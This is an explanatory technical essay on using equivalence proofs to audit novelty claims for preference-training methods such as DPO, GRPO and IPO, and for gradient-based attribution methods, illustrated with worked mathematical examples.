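# Using equivalence proofs to audit claims of new methods in AI alignment

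## What a claim of a new method asserts, and the methods examined here

An equivalence proof in machine learning shows that two methods that look different are the same in some exact sense. For example, they may give the same output on every input, or the same model may be optimal under both. Such proofs are especially relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside those systems. Both fields produce many new methods, and many of these turn out to be closely related to something simpler. A reduction is a result showing that a method is the same as a simpler or older one, in a stated sense and under stated conditions. The simpler method is called the reduced form.

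Several reductions have the word "secretly" in their titles. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and proved that the resulting model also works as a scoring function for answers. *From r to Q: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), by a partly overlapping team, gave a version of the argument that works word by word. After many variants of DPO had appeared, *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) derived eight DPO-type training losses from a single formula.

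The word "secretly" then spread to papers on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave *It Takes Two* the subtitle "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that a close relative of GRPO can naturally be read as a way to learn from answers the current model did not produce. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO, which gives one reward to a whole answer, matches a procedure that rewards the separate steps within the answer.

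"Secretly" means different things in different titles. Sullivan and Koller proved that two losses are exactly equal, given two assumptions about how training runs. Wu and colleagues drew a looser link between GRPO and DPO. Both methods raise the probability of better answers and lower that of worse ones, but DPO uses a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, while GRPO samples new answers during training. Giving both results the same weight would therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about one of them.

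### The three parts of a novelty claim

A paper that introduces a method usually claims that the procedure is new, that it does something earlier procedures do not, and that it performs better. The abstract of the DPO paper makes all three claims. The new procedure writes the reward model in a different way, which turns the training problem into simple classification. Unlike earlier methods, it trains on preferences without reinforcement learning and without sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it controlled sentiment better than the standard reinforcement-learning approach and gave equal or better answers in summarization and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

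These claims can fail separately, which is a reason to judge them separately. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, argue that the novelty of research proposals in general should be judged claim by claim, because even highly original papers are not original in every contribution. They gathered 160 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, each with one contribution that a reviewer had attributed to an earlier paper. The conference accepted 62 of them anyway.

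Their own novelty checker sorts claims into problem, methodology, resource and result, and it caught 97% of published papers that a language model had reworded to look like new proposals. However, it compares descriptions, largely from titles and abstracts. Two formulas with different derivations and vocabularies may still be equal, and checking this requires working through the algebra.

A reduction uses algebra to test claims that a method's procedure or function is new. If two losses agree for every model and every dataset, the later one is not a new procedure, even if its derivation is original, and it cannot do anything the earlier one could not. Weaker results rule out fewer claims. For example, Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a new way to pursue the same objective as existing reinforcement learning from human feedback, so showing that the two share an objective does not contradict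 their claim.

A claim that a new method performs better usually has to be tested by experiment. A proof that two methods are exactly identical would settle the claim, since any gap between their results must come from chance or from the code, but most reductions don't prove that much. Tutunov and colleagues ran no experiments, so their formula doesn't show which of the eight losses trains the best model. That would take a matched comparison, in which the methods get the same data, starting model, tuning effort and evaluation.

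*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO with plain DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs each. No variant scored significantly above plain DPO, which averaged 49.76%. Plain DPO's results had a spread of about 2.3 points, and the threshold for significance was strict because there were many comparisons. If the variants' results varied as much, one of them would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significant. The result counts against any claim of a large gain, but it does not prove the losses equivalent. It is a benchmark tie, meaning that the methods scored about the same on a test.

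Showing that a method reduces to an existing one is not an accusation. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's main conferences, treat originality, quality and significance as separate criteria. They state that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that new insight into existing methods counts equally.

### Training a language model on human preferences

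Much of the work on reductions concerns one training pipeline, and a handful of terms are enough to describe it.

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate good answers that people have written to prompts. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

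Each such choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The person prefers the second answer.

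To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

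With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, so we can infer differences in reward from preference data, but not absolute levels. Several of the proofs about DPO depend on this.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers often build one by replacing the final layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

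The last stage is to train the policy to produce answers that score well. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift into odd text that exploits the model's errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

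$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. It works as a distance penalty, although it is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two policies changes its value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines reward and penalty in one objective, averaged over prompts:

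$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily a policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that matches the reference has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its score is 0.5. Always answering A raises the expected reward to 1 but adds a penalty of 0.35, for a score of 0.65. Answering A 90% of the time gives an expected reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.18, for a higher score of 0.72. The best policy answers A about 88% of the time, so B keeps a probability of about 12% even when the preference for A is perfectly clear.

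Developers usually pursue this objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. DPO builds on the fact that the objective's best policy has an exact formula. Where a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can drop the reward model and reward right answers over wrong ones, often using GRPO.

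### Methods for looking inside a model and changing what it does

The remaining methods are for interpretability and control. Attribution divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs or training examples, so that researchers can investigate which words in a prompt or documents in the training data led to an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They use labelled examples to train the probe to detect a particular concept.

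A sparse autoencoder is used when there are no labels. It rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single directions will correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how their team at OpenAI compared a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning and selected the directions whose activity differed most.

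Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Activation addition, an early version from 2023, controls properties such as topic and sentiment using a single pair of examples and no training, according to the summary by MATS, an AI safety research programme.

### The four steps of an audit

An auditor first states in what sense two methods are the same. They may have identical outputs, one may be a special case of the other, or they may share only a best solution or an average direction of training. Each of these supports a different conclusion. Sullivan and Koller specify the sense precisely in their result on GRPO, claiming that for every group of sampled answers, the GRPO loss equals another loss that rewards individual steps. A step is a passage that several answers share from the start, and its reward is the average reward of the answers that contain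 it.

The auditor next examines the proof and its conditions. Sullivan and Koller's proof requires that the loss average over tokens (the word fragments a model produces) rather than over whole answers, and that training make only one update per batch of samples. The auditor then has to check whether these conditions hold in real training and whether the result is trivial there. It would be trivial if no two answers in a group began alike, because the step rewards would reduce to the ordinary reward for the whole answer. In one training run with groups of six answers, this happened in only 12 of 6,700 groups. That is weak evidence that the result matters in practice, since two answers that share just an opening word can be enough to keep a group out of this count. Sullivan and Koller provide stronger evidence with their finding that the shared portion of the answers grew sharply as training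 went on.

The auditor then compares the method with its reduced form under matched conditions, unless the two are exactly equal and there is nothing to compare. Sullivan and Koller proved an exact equality for GRPO and used it to identify a flaw in how GRPO weights shared passages. They then tested a corrected version against the original in an identical set-up. The corrected version scored higher in 15 of 20 pairings of training set-up and benchmark, though often by less than the margin of error. On one mathematics competition, it scored 36.7% and the original scored 33.3%, each with a margin of about nine points.

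Finally, the auditor decides which parts of the novelty claim still hold. Here, the idea that step-by-step credit requires a separate step-level reward model fails, because GRPO already assigns some credit of that kind whenever answers overlap and the two conditions are met. A reward model trained on human judgments of each step might still do better, because those judgments contain information that no average of final scores contains.

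## Stating which kind of equivalence is claimed

Computer scientists do not always agree on whether two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) gives the example of two algorithms that sort numbers, one into increasing order and the other into decreasing order. We could regard them as one algorithm with two ways of formatting its output, or as one algorithm applied to two orderings of the numbers. But someone who needs the smallest number first will regard them as different.

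An auditor can avoid this dispute by stating exactly what two methods have in common. Most reductions in alignment and interpretability make one of five claims, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Claim | Outputs | Training path | Behaviour on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Equal on every input, for the stated class of models | Equal, for training rules with the same start and the same random draws | Equal within that class |
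| Special case | Equal once a setting is fixed | Equal at that setting | Equal at that setting |
| Shared expected update | Can differ after training | Same average step from the same point, but noise can differ | Can differ |
| Shared optimum | Equal only if both methods reach the same optimum | Can differ | Equal only if both reach the optimum and there is just one |
| Bound or approximation | Close wherever the error is known to be small | Can differ | Unknown outside the range of the bound |

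None of the five settles cost. Even two procedures with equal outputs can need very different amounts of computation.

### Identity and special cases

Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, discuss four optimization algorithms that different researchers had proposed for different problems. One of them keeps two sequences of points, $x$ and $z$. If $F$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size, each round computes

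$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta F(z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = x_{k+1} - \eta F(z_k)$$

Another keeps a single sequence:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta F(2x_k - x_{k-1})$$

In the two-sequence algorithm, $-\eta F(z_k)$ equals $x_{k+1} - x_k$. Substituting this into the formula for $z$ gives $z_{k+1} = 2x_{k+1} - x_k$. Both algorithms therefore evaluate the gradient at the same points and produce the same sequence when their starting points match. The equivalence is an identity, so neither algorithm can converge in fewer steps than the other.

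The proof assumes that the problem is unconstrained. Three of the four algorithms originally included a step that moves each point back into an allowed region. With that step, $x_{k+1} - x_k$ need not equal $-\eta F(z_k)$, so the substitution fails. Zhao and colleagues note that some of the equivalences then no longer hold. They also note that equivalent algorithms can differ in numerical stability and lead to different generalizations, so proving two algorithms equivalent does not make one of them useless.

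A special case is an identity at one setting of a more general method. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, describe a family of losses for preference pairs. Each loss applies a function $f$ to $\beta\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer:

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

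Choosing $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, and $f(z) = (z-1)^2$ gives a variant called IPO. A result that holds for every $f$ holds for both, but a result about DPO may not hold for the rest of the family. For example, if people always prefer the same answer in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, so training keeps increasing $\rho$. The IPO loss is lowest at $\beta\rho = 1$ and rises after that.

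### Shared expected updates

Reinforcement learning updates the policy on sampled answers, so every update is partly random. Two training rules have the same expected update if, from any given policy, they change the parameters in the same direction on average. The average changes may differ in size by a constant positive factor, since this is equivalent to using a different step size.

Suppose a policy chooses between answer A, with reward 11, and answer B, with reward 10, and currently gives each a probability of 50%. Raising its single parameter makes A more likely. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning rule, computes an update by multiplying the sampled answer's reward by a score term, which is the rate at which that answer's log-probability rises with the parameter. The score term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so sampling A gives an update of 5.5, sampling B gives −5, and the mean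 update is 0.25.

If we now subtract a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards, sampling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and sampling B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. Both samples give the same value, so the noise is gone. The mean is unchanged because the score terms average to zero, which cancels the baseline.

The two rules can still produce different policies. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, a single draw of B cuts the probability of A from 50% to less than 1%, and the policy will then sample B almost every time. With the baseline, either draw raises the probability of A to 56%. The rules have the same average update only when they start from the same policy, and after one step their policies differ.

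Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can determine which action a policy settles on. They gave a policy three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and trained it with natural policy gradient, a rule that takes larger steps on actions the policy rarely chooses. They compared the baseline that minimizes noise with one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines produce equally noisy updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with each of the other two settled on the second-best. When the baseline is low, almost any sampled action seems better than expected and becomes more likely, so the policy can commit early to a poor choice.

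Chung and colleagues also proved that, in one three-action problem, the least noisy baseline can fail while a noisier one succeeds with probability 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's own average reward as the baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy. A proof that two rules have the same expected update therefore shows that they optimize the same objective, but showing that they reach the same model requires further argument.

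### Shared optima

The functions $(\theta-3)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^4$ both have their minimum at $\theta = 3$. At $\theta = 3.1$ their gradients are 0.2 and 0.004, so the squared function's gradient is 50 times larger. At $\theta = 5$ the gradients are 4 and 32, so the fourth power's gradient is 8 times larger. Because this ratio varies with $\theta$, no fixed change of step size makes gradient descent take the same steps on both functions.

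The difference matters when the number of training steps is limited. Starting from 3.1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum in four steps on the squared function and in about 375 steps on the fourth power. A developer who stops after 100 steps gets 3.00 with the squared function and 3.07 with the fourth power.

Whether two objectives share an optimum can also depend on how flexible the model is. Suppose three examples have targets of 0, 0 and 3. A model with a separate parameter for each example can fit all three exactly, whether we penalize squared errors or fourth powers. But if the model has only one parameter and must predict the same value for all three, the best prediction is 1 under squared errors and about 1.33 under fourth powers. An equivalence proved for unrestricted models can therefore fail for a real model that is too small to fit every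 example.

The main theorem of Tang and colleagues establishes a shared optimum. Directly minimizing the preference loss for a function $f$ gives the same policy as RLHF with a reward model fitted using the same $f$, if every optimization is exact. The theorem matches each direct loss with its own RLHF counterpart, so it does not imply that DPO and IPO share an optimum with each other.

Tang and colleagues also show how training can miss such an optimum. Near the reference policy, the direct losses act like a squared penalty on $\rho$, measured on the training data, rather than like RLHF's KL penalty. In a toy example with one parameter, both penalties are zero when the policy equals the reference policy, but the squared penalty has other minima far away. Gradient descent can stop at one of these while the KL divergence is still large.

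Some pairs of objectives share an optimum only under a certain condition. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that an elaborate objective and a simpler one have the same optimal policies if a ratio built from their derivatives is positive and the same for every answer to a prompt. An auditor can check this condition by calculating the ratio for the objective in question.

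Preference objectives that all widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers can do so in different ways. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compares such objectives and finds that some often suppress the rejected answer without much harm to the preferred one. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%. Training could move the preferred and rejected answers to 20% and 5%, or to 8% and 2%. The preferred answer ends up four times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, but in the second case it is less likely than before training.

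### Bounds and approximations

A bound limits how far apart two quantities can be. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard bound to DPO's accuracy, meaning how often training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. If the DPO loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore only guarantees that accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of the best.

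An approximation may hold only in one region. When $z$ is close to zero, the DPO loss is close to a parabola:

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

At $z = 0.5$ the DPO loss and the parabola are both about 0.474. At $z = 5$ the DPO loss is 0.007 and the parabola is 1.32, because the parabola rises after its minimum at $z = 2$ while the DPO loss keeps falling as $z$ increases. Tang and colleagues use this kind of expansion to show that losses in their family resemble the squared loss of IPO when the policy is near the reference policy. This does not show that DPO and IPO are nearly the same after long training.

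### Why a benchmark tie is not an equivalence

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly. If they fail on entirely different questions, their outputs differ on 40 of the 100 even though their scores are equal, and they may also disagree on questions outside the test. A tie can also arise because the test is too easy or too noisy to separate the methods, or because neither method was tuned enough.

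Methods that are provably different can still perform about equally well. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with several losses from their family, and the best results were similar across losses, even though the DPO and IPO losses lead to different policies when people always prefer the same answer. Conversely, Chung and colleagues tested several baselines and found that rules with the same expected update reached different results. Similar performance is still useful for choosing a method, since a developer can reasonably pick the cheaper of two methods that perform equally well on the task at hand.

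### A checklist for reading a proof

Five questions cover most of the ways in which a correct proof can fail to apply to a real method.

1. Which models does the proof cover? Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that two attribution methods agree on networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The result does not carry over to networks with other units.

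2. Does the proof assume infinite data? Wills and colleagues separate four sources of error in DPO. People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the network may be too small, the data are finite, and the optimizer may stop early. Collecting more data reduces only the error due to finite data.

3. Can training reach the optimum? The model may be too small to represent it, or the optimizer may get stuck. Sometimes there is nothing to reach. If people always prefer the same answer in a pair, no finite value of $\rho$ minimizes the DPO loss on that pair.

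4. Which parts of the real algorithm did the authors leave out? Common omissions are clipping, which limits the effect of large policy changes, length normalization, which divides a score by the length of the answer, and extra regularizers. Tang and colleagues count a method called SLiC as a special case only after dropping a supervised-learning term from its loss. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive a simple objective for GRPO by replacing averages over sampled answers with exact ones. If an omitted part does much of the work, the proof describes a method that nobody uses.

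5. Did anyone know the simpler form before? Ancona and colleagues credit their ReLU result to two papers from 2016, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier authors had pointed out many of the equivalences among their four algorithms. If the reduced form is a published method, the reduction counts against the later method's claim to be new. If the reduced form is itself new, the reduction has produced a simpler method, and the original may still have been a real advance.

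### When a unified framework is too broad to be informative

Papers often present a "unified framework" in which many methods appear as special cases. One objection is that a broad enough framework unifies anything. For example, every training method changes a model's parameters by some amount that depends on the data and the current parameters, so we could correctly describe all training methods as special cases of $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + G(\theta, \text{data})$, but nothing would follow from this.

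A useful test is whether membership of the family predicts anything that could have been false. The Bradley–Terry model passes because it requires the log-odds of people's choices to add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of hidden scores fits, even though the ranking is consistent. A larger network cannot fix this, because the problem lies in the preferences. Wills and colleagues measure such failures by summing the log-odds around each triangle of answers, and prove that scores exist exactly when every sum is zero. They leave a practical way to estimate this measure from real data to future work.

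*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) does less well on this test. It describes six methods, including DPO, IPO and GRPO, as special cases of one objective, but its theorem covers only DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC. The objective takes a pair of answers and measures both against a reference policy, so two of the six methods don't fit it as written. KTO learns from single answers that people have labelled good or bad, and SimPO has no reference policy.

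Raheja and Pochhi also sort methods by preference model, regularization and source of data, and call this taxonomy predictive. However, in their introduction they attribute mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's answers, to KL penalties that are too strong, while in their summary table they attribute it to weak regularization and recommend a stronger penalty. Without a rule for when each explanation applies, almost any result would fit. Their discussion of data is more informative because it includes a claim that experiments could contradict. They cite a theorem from earlier work that methods trained on a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need the data to cover a wider range of answers than methods that sample new answers during training.

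In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) defines a very broad family of methods, then adds conditions that can exclude methods from it. His algorithm, Opal, describes a loss using three operations on the margin between two answers: adding a term, multiplying by a weight and applying a function. Any loss based on such a margin fits this description, so fitting it is uninformative. Gaikwad then requires the added terms to be differences between scores, the weights to be the same for every pair of answers to a prompt, and the function to be strictly monotone (always rising or always falling).

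GRPO fails the condition on weights. When two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 form a group by themselves, their normalized scores differ by 2. Adding two more answers, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks the difference to about 0.9. The weight GRPO gives a pair therefore depends on the other answers in the group, which Gaikwad's conditions do not allow.

When two methods pass and match, Gaikwad calls them "algebraically equivalent", which he defines as having the same preference ordering and the same optimal decisions. He says that their gradients can differ, so in the terms used here the claim is closer to a shared optimum than to the identity the name suggests.

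Conditions like these exclude methods only if authors enforce them. Gaikwad lists IPO as meeting all three, although its squared loss is not monotone because it falls and then rises. Tang and colleagues describe their family as built from convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere, but include the Savage loss, which is not convex.

Their framework still yielded a testable prediction. Squared losses stop or reverse the growth of $\rho$ once it is large enough, while the logistic loss of DPO and the exponential loss keep increasing it. Squared losses should therefore keep the policy closer to the reference policy at a given $\beta$, and work best with a smaller $\beta$. In a summarization experiment, the squared losses performed best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The approximation near the reference policy would not have predicted this difference, because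 it assigns the squared and exponential losses equal strength.

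## Reducing attribution methods to gradients

Researchers use input attribution to find out, for example, how much each word of a film review contributed to a classifier labelling the review positive. Of four popular methods, one takes a derivative, one averages derivatives along a path, and two pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that all four multiply the input by some version of the gradient. The methods differ only in how they compute that gradient, so we can work out exactly when they agree.

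### The four formulas

Let $S(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the score for one class, and let $R_i$ be the contribution of input $x_i$. The simplest method is gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is larger for the second investment because an extra dollar there adds more to the final capital. But if the person put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

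Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input. The baseline stands for an absence of information and is often all zeros:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

These contributions always add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property known as completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands its value back through the network. Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$ and outputs $x_j = f(z_j)$, where $f$ is a nonlinearity. In the version called ε-LRP, the relevance of a unit $i$ in the layer below is

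$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, r_j$$

An input that supplies half of $z_j$ therefore receives half of unit $j$'s relevance. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the proofs treat it as negligible.

DeepLIFT, in its "Rescale" form, works with changes from a baseline. It starts with $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$ at the output and uses

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(x_i - \bar{x}_i)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j} \, r_j$$

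where $\bar{z}_j$ is the value of $z_j$ when the network receives the baseline.

### Replacing the slope at each nonlinearity

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes $f'(z)$ at the nonlinearities it crosses. Ancona and colleagues keep this formula but allow any function $g(z)$ in place of $f'(z)$:

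$$\frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big)$$

They then show that ε-LRP equals the input times this modified gradient, with $g(z) = f(z)/z$. The proof works backwards from the output. At the output the claim is trivial, because the relevance is the output itself and the modified gradient of the output with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that $r_j = x_j \, \partial^g S / \partial x_j$ for every unit in some layer. Putting this into the ε-LRP rule gives, for the layer below,

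$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j} \, x_j \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ji} \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j} \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}$$

The middle step uses $x_j = f(z_j)$, and the last applies the chain rule with $g$ in place of the slope. The claim therefore holds for each layer in turn, down to the inputs.

The proof for DeepLIFT only requires comparing definitions. DeepLIFT combines "multipliers" using the chain rule, just as one would combine gradients. The multiplier of a linear layer is its weight, which is also its gradient, and the multiplier of a nonlinearity is the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

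| Method | Multiplies | Uses at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $x_i$ | $f'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | $(f(z)-f(\bar{z}))/(z-\bar{z})$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | $f'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged along the path |

The result lets a programmer implement ε-LRP by overriding the gradient of the activation function, which takes five lines of code in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but not networks in which one unit's activation multiplies another's.

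### When the methods coincide

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope whether $z$ is positive or negative, so ε-LRP and gradient × input are identical in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases. The two methods can differ with other nonlinearities. For tanh at $z = 1$, the slope is 0.42 and $f(z)/z$ is 0.76. For a sigmoid at $z = 0.01$, the slope is 0.25 and $f(z)/z$ is about 50, because a sigmoid outputs roughly one half when its input is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP fails to produce meaningful attributions in sigmoid networks, and they suggest that such large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few inputs.

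ε-LRP matches DeepLIFT under different conditions. The baseline must be zero, the network must have no biases, and the nonlinearity must satisfy $f(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do. A zero input then makes every $\bar{z}$ zero, and the DeepLIFT ratio becomes $f(z)/z$.

If a network uses only ReLUs and has no biases, and the baseline is zero, both sets of conditions hold and Integrated Gradients also gives the same attributions. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales its output by the same number and leaves the same ReLUs switched on. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line equals its value at the input.

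A small network makes this concrete:

$$S = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad x = (2, 1)$$

The two units receive 3 and 1, so the output is 4. Both are switched on, so the gradient is $(2, -1+1) = (2, 0)$, and gradient × input gives $(4, 0)$. In ε-LRP, the first unit has relevance 3. Its inputs contributed 4 and −1 to that value, so they receive 4 and −1. The second unit passes its relevance of 1 to $x_2$, which cancels the −1 and gives $(4, 0)$. DeepLIFT uses the same arithmetic because every baseline value is zero. Integrated Gradients averages a constant gradient of $(2, 0)$ and also gives $(4, 0)$.

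Adding a bias of −1 to the first unit makes it $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. Its pre-activation is now 2, and the output falls to 3. The gradient at the input is still $(2, 0)$, so gradient × input still gives $(4, 0)$, which no longer sums to the output. ε-LRP also gives $(4, 0)$ and assigns the missing −1 to the bias, which contributes to $z$ but is not an input.

For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The first unit's input at that point is $3\alpha - 1$, so the unit is off for the first third of the path and on for the rest. The average gradient is therefore $(2 \times \tfrac{2}{3}, \; -\tfrac{2}{3} + 1) = (\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, and multiplying by the input gives $(\tfrac{8}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. DeepLIFT divides the change in the first unit's output, from 0 to 2, by the change in its input, from −1 to 2, which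 gives a ratio of $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The resulting attributions are also $(\tfrac{8}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which add up to 3.

### Why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can part

The last two methods agree here because the network has one hidden layer. As the input moves along a straight line, so does each $z$, and the average slope of a nonlinearity along the way is exactly its rise over its run:

$$\int_0^1 f'(\bar{z} + \alpha(z - \bar{z})) \, d\alpha = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

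With two hidden layers, a path through the network crosses two nonlinearities. Integrated Gradients multiplies their slopes at each point between the baseline and the input, then averages the products. DeepLIFT averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages, which usually gives a different result.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both satisfy completeness but can give different attributions for the same function. For example, $S = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at $(2, 1)$. Along the line from zero to this point, the inner unit switches on halfway and the outer unit switches on two thirds of the way. Both partial derivatives of $S$ are therefore 1 for the last third of the path and 0 before it, so Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. In DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, each unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0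 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each unit. The contribution of $x_1$ passes through both units and is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The contribution of $x_2$ passes through only the outer unit and is $1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

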